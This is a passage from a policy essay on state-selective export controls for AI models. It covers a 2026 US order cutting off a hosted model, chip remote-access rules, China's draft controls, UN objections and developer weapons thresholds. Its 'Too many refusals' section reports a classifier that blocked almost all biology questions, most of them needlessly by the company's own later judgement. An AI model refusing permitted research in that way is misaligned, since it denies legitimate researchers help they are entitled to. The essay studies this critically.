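No court has ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American company with a platform built on Fable 5 and employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that it also planned to seek an injunction. Legion argued that the order went beyond the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, says in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Commerce can make the same legal claim again, and if it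 withdraws the next letter within three weeks, a court may again have no chance to rule.

### Cyber capability and weapons uplift

Nothing in the public dispute concerned nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. BIS has separate catch-all controls for those, and Lutnick's letter did not cite them. The case therefore provides no evidence that Fable 5 could help a state build such a weapon, or that cutting off a state's access would slow its weapons work.

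In this case, the government could impose a state-selective restriction on a hosted model within hours, and the company could comply just as quickly, but only by cutting off everybody. A developer that had to refuse nerve-agent advice to only some nationalities would face the same problem of identifying users.

The solution of 26 June is harder to apply to chemical weapons. Commerce and Anthropic needed a list of trusted organisations because thousands of legitimate users, such as banks and power companies looking for flaws in their own software, want much the same answers as an attacker. Far fewer people have a legitimate need for detailed help with a nerve agent, so a developer can refuse that help to everyone with much less harm to legitimate users.

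The letter also restricted the whole model, although the concern was hacking. Commerce evidently thought it couldn't rely on the safeguards to block hacking while allowing other uses. If officials applied the same reasoning to a gap in a model's biology safeguards, foreign users would also lose the model's help with unrelated tasks such as tax returns.

### Customers look for other suppliers

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026), Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign customers learned from the June letter not to depend on American AI. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and promoted it as access without borders. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model free of "the risk of export controls".

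Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three as responses to the letter, but only the advertising can have been one, because models take too long to train. Their figures also show that the shift to Chinese open models began before the letter. These models went from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users with many different models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. Low prices probably explain much of that increase. But the letter gave governments a new reason to want a model that runs on their own machines, and Chinese open models were already available.

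They write that a "deployed commercial AI model is not enriched uranium", because it can't be contained without consequences for the many people who rely on it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls depend on physical goods that officials can trace by serial number, which software lacks. This objection is fair for models that anyone can download, but less convincing for hosted models, which developers can switch off more easily than customs officers can stop a shipment.

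### Chips in overseas data centres

In November 2026 BIS returned to controlling hardware. Chinese companies couldn't import the best American chips, but they could rent them in data centres in other countries, including Malaysia and Thailand. An interim rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from China or another state under an arms embargo.

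Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. Suppose a Spanish company buys 2,000 H100s and plans to rent 900 to a Chinese firm. The American seller needs a licence if it knows of the plan. It wouldn't need one if the plan were to rent out only 700, unless the data centre shared its work with other data centres and their combined total passed the threshold.

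The legal basis is firmer than in June because BIS didn't have to claim that renting a chip is an export. The rule controls the shipment of the chip and treats the remote customer's use as the chip's end use. According to BIS's press release (2026), the rule brings protections for remote access closer to the controls on physical shipments.

The same rule added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. It exempts buyers whose ultimate parent company is American, as long as the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. Brazil belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the other four countries belong to the Non-Aligned Movement.

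BIS also used the rule to delete most of the Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the control list entry for model weights. The United States has thus moved from a worldwide system with a list of trusted states to a list of suspect destinations, the opposite of what it did for chemical equipment in 2005. This spares most countries the paperwork but singles out the five on the list.

### China's draft controls

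A month earlier, on 16 October, China's commerce ministry had published its own draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models overseas, but would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

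American lawyers disagreed in June about whether using a model remotely is an export. China's draft takes the traditional view that it is not, so the draft would disturb ordinary foreign users much less than Lutnick's letter did. It also makes China's complaints about other countries' export controls a little awkward.

### Objections at the United Nations and elsewhere

China complained on 4 December 2026, seven weeks after publishing the draft, when its foreign ministry linked AI to the General Assembly's fourth resolution on peaceful uses. According to Yicai's *中国提交的决议再获高票通过* (2026), the ministry said the resolution reflected the legitimate demands of developing countries, and condemned the abuse of export controls and the piling of restrictions on other states. But the three treaty clauses on peaceful uses cover nuclear energy, biology and chemistry, and no treaty promises anyone access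 to AI, so a government that objects to an AI control has to rely on fairness or on general trade law.

Governments of developing countries have so far been more cautious, even when an American rule names them. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that, after the November rule, Singapore called itself a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with the country to evade other countries' laws. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that two Singaporean ministries were studying the details. Singapore did not call the rule discriminatory in either response. It may agree with part of the rule, since smuggling harms its reputation. A government that wants to get off a list also has good reason to be polite, and the Emirates had just shown how much a good relationship with Washington can achieve.

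On 25 November the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) says the text affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and development, and supports an international scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The draft was about who should discuss AI, so the vote is weak evidence of what governments think about export controls.

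Cuba said in the debate that developing countries need a meaningful part in creating AI and setting its rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next global dialogue. This resembles the Group of 77's long-standing complaint that international bodies promise cooperation and then don't pay for it. But the group's 134 members did not all vote the same way. Paraguay, another member, voted against, and only 79 governments in total voted in favour.

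The objection India recorded that day was to the treatment of public food stocks in a separate text on trade, which it supported. India has reasons to be careful about a general campaign against selective controls. It gained a great deal from a selective exception in 2008, and it now has a vote in three of the four export control regimes.

### The American and allied replies

The United States told the Second Committee that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Most US allies objected to the procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. These objections don't address Cuba's point about who sets the rules, though they may be good reasons to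 vote against a Russian draft.

The US government replies that its export controls are narrow and that everyone else is welcome to buy. BIS says that it wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, and that the November rule only stops buyers from evading existing restrictions. Sacks said of the abandoned tiers that diffusion "should be a good word". The American reply is largely true compared with the Diffusion Rule, because most countries now face fewer requirements. However, it was untrue for two and a half weeks in June, and it is less true for a Malaysian data centre with an American competitor.

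The United States has also weakened its own case by bargaining over the controls. In April 2025 it restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China on the ground that the chip could significantly advance Chinese AI, but in July it agreed to approve them. In June it had lifted restrictions on chip-design software in exchange for Chinese rare earths, as the United States Studies Centre recounts. The November 2026 rule came out as President Trump was leaving for talks in China, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). Such bargaining makes it harder to persuade other countries that the controls exist only for security, although a government may reasonably trade one commercial restriction for another. It would be surprising if the Australia Group lifted controls on a nerve-agent ingredient in return for minerals.

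## What does the record predict for rules that deny AI weapons help to some states only?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) briefly included a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear work of "moderately resourced state programs". The company expected such a model to need protection against thieves working for governments. The threshold didn't name or rank states, so it would have applied equally to a model that could help a Belgian programme and one that could help a North Korean programme.

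That wording lasted less than a year. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* referred instead to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The July 2026 version refers to a "well-resourced team", for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model crosses the threshold if such a team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists able to design a new chemical or biological weapon as deadly as COVID-19. Both a small state programme and a rich cult fit this description. States now appear mainly in the policy's recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone. One recommendation is that, once models can automate research, developers should be able to argue that even users "backed by top-tier states" can't do much more harm with them.

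OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts weapons risks by the user's skill. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats, and the third if it helps an expert create a dangerous new one. These tiers do not refer to states either. OpenAI adds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a government would have to judge how much a model helps a nuclear programme.

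Anthropic's rules for users are just as general. They forbid all users to design, make or acquire these weapons, or to evade export controls in order to obtain weapons. The commercial terms distinguish between countries. A version from Anthropic (2024) allowed customers to use the service only in supported ones. In an unsupported country, such a rule shuts out schools as well as weapons laboratories. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a page from a service that tracks companies' terms, also points to a clause on separate contracts with certain government customers. A developer that wanted to make an exception for a friendly state would probably use a clause of that kind.

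State weapons programmes still influence what developers do. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical and biological weapons programmes. The company does not name the states, and its safeguards apply to users everywhere.

A rule that denies help to some states only would add little when a request is openly for chemical or biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention ban those weapons for all their parties, so a developer ought not to help even a friendly state build them. Nuclear weapons are different because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states that have them. Outside the nuclear case, the rule would mostly affect ambiguous requests, where the same answer could help a vaccine maker or a weapons programme.

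### How far does the comparison hold?

| | Nuclear, chemical and biological exports | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier controls | An item with measurable features | A general ability to help |
| Who receives it | A named buyer at an address | An account holder, sometimes behind another company's product |
| Inspectors in the recipient state | For nuclear material and declared chemical plants, but not for biology | None |
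| Who decides | A government licensing office | Usually the developer |
| What the recipient gets in return | Treaty clauses on peaceful uses | No equivalent promise |
| Number of suppliers | Few for the most sensitive items | Few for the strongest models, but weights can be copied |

Officials can measure a pump's materials and flow rate, but they have no comparable measure of a model's ability to explain why an experiment failed. Developers test for dangerous abilities, but only indirectly, and OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had crossed it. SIPRI warns that controlling all widely useful models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

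The developer of a hosted model knows less than a pump manufacturer about who the customer is. But it can read the customer's later requests and cut off access, while the manufacturer can't see what happens to a pump after export. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) relies on this ability, pairing access for trusted institutions with monitoring and the power to narrow or revoke that access. Monitoring partly substitutes for inspectors, though it shows only what the user types, not what is in the laboratory.

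Licensing officers also have intelligence reports and other governments' denial notifications, while a developer has public information and what a government chooses to tell it. The developer's desire to sell its product and its need to stay on good terms with its home government would both affect how it treats a borderline customer.

The most important difference is that model weights can be copied. A. Q. Khan passed on centrifuge designs in 1974, and Pakistan needed about four years to get machines running. Someone who steals a model's weights can use them as soon as they have enough chips. For models that could help design new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current standard, which its 2025 policy described as a defence against thieves who don't work for a state. It recommends that the industry go further, to roughly the fourth of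 five security levels defined by the think tank RAND. Anthropic's actual security may well exceed its minimum. But a government that can't get answers from a model has a good reason to steal it, and a rule about who may ask questions doesn't prevent theft.

### Criteria in public, country names in national law

Future policies will probably describe users and their conduct without naming countries, as both supplier groups' guidelines do. Criteria are easier to agree on than names, and they cover undiscovered programmes. Anthropic's move from "state programs" to "teams" fits this pattern only loosely, because the company said it revised the threshold in May 2026 to track the threat better.

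Developers have more reason than governments to avoid naming states, because they sell to customers worldwide and seldom have the intelligence to defend a list of suspects. A government faces less commercial pressure and can give officials a list to enforce. For example, the interim American rule on chips that took effect on 19 November 2026 named five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. AI controls will likely follow the existing arrangement for pumps, in which governments name states in national law and keep the shared text neutral.

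### Exceptions for allies

India got its exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group with the help of a powerful sponsor, and the United Arab Emirates got easier access to American chips partly because of its military ties. Access to AI for biology could also come to depend on ties to powerful states. In May 2026 OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research, to some public health and biodefence bodies, which its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes as "select U.S. government and allied partners". *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the company had briefed the White House and several federal agencies. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* says that the company is working with the US government to set up access to its strongest models for life scientists.

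A practical reason for this is that a company in California would struggle to vet a foreign health ministry without the US government's help. The US government knows its allies best and has more reason to vouch for them, so a ministry in a country that isn't an ally may have nobody to vouch for it.

Private firms, however, may be less tied to alliances than licensing offices are, because they benefit from good customers in any country. OpenAI runs a parallel programme for outside developers of biodefence tools that is open to qualified applicants worldwide, and it is giving access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccines. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the new organisations using Anthropic's restricted cybersecurity model were in 15 countries, though the company didn't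 name them. I expect alliances to matter most for government users and least for companies and universities.

### Too many refusals

Catch-all controls give pump manufacturers a reason to turn down doubtful orders. An AI developer under a similar duty would have even more reason to be cautious, because it would lose almost nothing by refusing one question.

Developers have already refused a great deal without any such duty. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with an automated classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to Opus 5, a less capable model. The company chose this because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier and cut these transfers by about 85 per cent in its tests. By the company's own later judgement, then, most of the original blocking was unnecessary for safety. OpenAI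 similarly admits in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers.

These figures show what developers do voluntarily, so we can only guess at the effect of a legal duty. A duty would probably make developers slower to loosen a classifier, since any relaxation could later look like negligence. But a developer can count its mistaken refusals and correct many of them within weeks, whereas a pump manufacturer rarely learns that a customer it turned away was honest. Excessive refusal may therefore be worse at first with AI but easier to fix, provided the law doesn't punish developers for fixing it.

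### Complaints without many refusals

EU governments refused perhaps one in forty individual applications for dual-use exports in 2024, yet developing countries have objected to the controls for decades. They object largely to who writes the rules and who gets exemptions, which a low refusal rate doesn't change. A selective AI rule would probably draw the same objection even if it blocked very few people.

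The grievance is stronger with AI in one respect. States that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty accepted limits in return for promised cooperation, but nobody has offered them anything for accepting limits on AI. The rules may also come from a foreign company or president. OpenAI's approved biodefence uses exclude dangerous experiments that make pathogens more harmful, and the company takes its definition of these experiments from an American executive order. The exclusion is sensible, but a laboratory in Nairobi that joins the programme has to work under a definition its government had no part in writing.

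Other features of AI could lead states to complain less. Diplomats have no treaty article on AI to cite, and a country that loses access to one model can often use another. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that national models in Singapore and the Emirates already build on Qwen, the open Chinese model family. Governments that can switch suppliers may do so instead of complaining.

### Delay, and probably a short one

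Export controls seem to have slowed determined governments without stopping them, because buyers found other ways to get the goods. A government that can't use an American model for its weapons programme can open accounts abroad, download an open model or steal a closed one.

Copying makes each of these routes faster than building a centrifuge. Graylin and Rosenwasser go further and argue that denial backfires. They write that the gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed after three years of American chip controls because the controls pushed Chinese laboratories to build cheaper systems and give them away. The narrowing is good evidence that controls don't preserve a lead for long, but it doesn't show that the controls caused it, since Chinese laboratories might have closed the gap sooner with unlimited chips.

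A weapons programme also needs more than a model. OpenAI points out that a nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment, and biological work needs laboratories and supplies. The older controls cover many of these goods and would probably still cause most of the delay. Refusing AI help should matter most to a state that has money and equipment but can't recruit one of the scarce specialists described in Anthropic's threshold, and less to a state with experienced weapons scientists.

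Any of these five predictions could fail. The table gives an observation that would count against each.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Shared texts will use criteria and not country names | A major developer or an international agreement publishes a list of states to be denied weapons-related help |
| Exceptions will follow alliances | Equally qualified institutes in allied and non-allied states get access at about the same rate |
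| Catch-all duties will cause too many refusals | After a duty takes effect, refusals of harmless test questions rise no faster than at developers the law doesn't cover |
| Objections will come even if refusals are rare | A selective rule runs for five years with few refusals, and the Non-Aligned Movement doesn't object |
| Determined states will be delayed but not stopped | Inspectors find that a well-funded programme gave up for lack of AI help, or that it lost no time at all |

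The last row will be the hardest to check. Governments learned how Iraq's programme had worked only after a war, and a programme that used a downloaded model might leave no purchase records.

### The same question from three countries

Suppose three people ask a hosted model for help with the same laboratory technique, which is useful for both vaccines and biological weapons. None of them explains why. One works at a public institute in the Netherlands, another at a university in Kenya, and the third at a hospital in a country that a new rule bars from receiving such help.

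Under the state-selective rule, the Dutch user gets an answer and the hospital researcher does not, even if she is working on a polio vaccine. The Kenyan user gets an answer if the rule restricts only a list of suspect states. If it exempts only trusted states, as American law does for chemical pumps, the developer needs a licence before it can reply to her.

This assumes the developer knows where its users are. Say it receives 1,000 such questions a month, of which 20 come openly from the listed country. One more comes from that country's weapons programme, through an account registered in Rotterdam. The rule blocks the 20 questions from people who had no reason to hide their location, but not the one it was meant to stop. It might catch a careless programme that uses its own address, but a state that can run a front company to buy vacuum pumps can also open a foreign account. The rule also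 wouldn't block an extremist in the Netherlands.

If the developer refuses everyone, all three users get a weaker model's answer, and the Rotterdam account gains nothing. But the Dutch and Kenyan researchers lose help that would probably have been harmless. They can apply for an exemption through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which asks about identity, affiliation and purpose. The form has no country test, but it asks customers to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person in charge of insider threats. A large Dutch institute probably has all of these already, while a small Kenyan laboratory may have to set them up. Sanctions law might stop an American company from considering the hospital researcher's application at all.

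Refusing everyone therefore limits the sorting of states to decisions about exemptions. That seems to me the better arrangement for weapons-related biology, because a weapons programme has to pass a check on an institution, which is harder than pretending to be in another country. But it is fair only if the Kenyan laboratory has a realistic chance of passing.

### Refuse everyone, or let users qualify?

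Refusing requests that are plainly about weapons, whoever makes them, has almost no downside, and both Anthropic and OpenAI already aim to do it. It requires no nationality check and gives no government grounds to say it was singled out.

The best argument against extending this to ambiguous requests comes from Anthropic, which explains that researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom, and that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen. A model that refuses all such work can't help develop the next drug of that kind. After the August update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and the company acknowledged that professional biologists couldn't yet use it for their research.

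Published criteria and a way to qualify would recover some of that value, because applicants could see what to improve. States outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group often can't. In 2024 Anthropic was planning tiered access based on a partner's trustworthiness and the benefit of its work, and OpenAI's application form is a working version of this idea. Researchers at RAND and the Carnegie Endowment suggested something similar for whole countries under the abandoned American tiers.

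A state can get around the criteria by building an institution that meets them. Libya called its chemical weapons plant a pharmaceutical factory, and a working vaccine institute with a real safety committee would be even better cover. The criteria also don't bind the developer. OpenAI may suspend or end access "in its sole discretion", much as the Australia Group's guidelines leave decisions to each government's "sole and sovereign judgment". The criteria would be more useful if the company gave written reasons for its decisions and allowed appeals to someone outside it, though it would have to keep some evidence secret.

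### A promise of civilian access

A guarantee of access for civilian work would give states something in return for accepting limits, which AI rules do not currently do. Graylin and Rosenwasser want the United States to keep its models open to the world and regulate them at home. OpenAI says it will ensure that advanced biological capabilities are available to "trusted defenders working in the public interest". Either proposal could be the start of such a guarantee, though neither promises states anything in return for accepting limits. Gibbons found that offers of nuclear technology helped persuade states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a similar offer might win support for restrictions on AI help with weapons. It would also give governments less reason to switch to open models that nobody monitors.

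In 1992 the Australia Group made a statement about removing controls but gave no date, and resentment followed, so any similar promise about AI should be worded carefully. A company can't guarantee much if its government can order it to cut off foreigners, as happened one Friday evening in June 2026. A guarantee that covered the most sensitive biology would be very useful to a weapons programme posing as a civilian one.

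Governments might be able to keep a narrower promise not to cut off ordinary medical, educational and commercial uses of AI models without notice and a stated reason. The dangerous parts of biology would still be left to the exemption process. This would protect most users while giving a weapons programme very little help.

### Should developers tell one another whom they refused?

A user banned by one developer can try another the same day. The supplier groups deal with this problem through denial notifications and the no-undercut rule. Developers have taken small steps in the same direction. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic said it was developing a way to share threat intelligence quickly with relevant partners, mainly to deal with jailbreaks. Sharing information about dangerous customers too would make it harder for them to switch developers, and might help developers notice patterns that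 each had missed alone.

The governments' system for sharing refusals would work badly if AI developers copied it directly. EU governments refuse several hundred transactions a year, and officials review each one. A popular model's classifiers probably block more requests than that in a day, many of them by mistake. If developers shared every block, one false alarm could lead several companies to refuse a toxicology student, and she would have no more chance to contest it than the buyers whom governments refuse now. The notices would also do little to stop individuals, who can open a new account under another name.

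Notices make more sense for organisations that a developer has verified, investigated and banned. Each notice could expire after a fixed time unless the developer renewed it, and the organisation could receive a copy unless a government asked for secrecy. Competitors would need legal advice before agreeing on whom not to serve, and a no-undercut rule between companies would be legally riskier than a duty only to pass on warnings.

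### A supplier group for AI

Anthropic's policy describes something like a supplier group, though the company doesn't call it that. Anthropic wants third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. It says that countries doing this through national law should harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. Developers under a credible regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. This last idea resembles the American licence exemption for Australia Group members and could create the same division between insiders and outsiders.

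SIPRI's proposed list entries would instead go through existing bodies, the Wassenaar Arrangement or the European Union. Brockmann thinks the Australia Group should emphasize controls that don't depend on lists more when technology is transferred electronically. The group already has some of the processes that controls on AI would need, including a meeting where officials compare assessments of particular countries and another for technical experts on new technologies.

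The best argument for a supplier group is that only a few companies make the strongest models, so a handful of governments could cover most of the supply. Without an agreement, the developer with the weakest safeguards can attract the customers the others refuse. Governments could also share intelligence they would not give to a company.

China is the main difficulty. Its laboratories release some of the best open models, so a group without China would leave out the easiest source of uncontrolled help. If China joined and the group worked by consensus, China and the United States could veto each other's proposals, and members might agree on little, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group shows. Keeping up with AI is another problem. The Australia Group usually meets twice a year, though it can adopt list changes between meetings if nobody objects by a deadline. Anthropic, by comparison, issued five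 versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons three months after introducing it.

A group could start with tasks that don't require its members to agree on which states to trust. Members could share methods for testing whether a model gives weapons uplift, warn one another about organisations caught seeking it, and set minimum security standards for model weights. These tasks might survive the rivalry between China and the United States, because both have reason to keep terrorists from getting help with biological weapons. Importing countries could help develop the tests from the start, because the tests also determine which of their scientists' questions a model will refuse.
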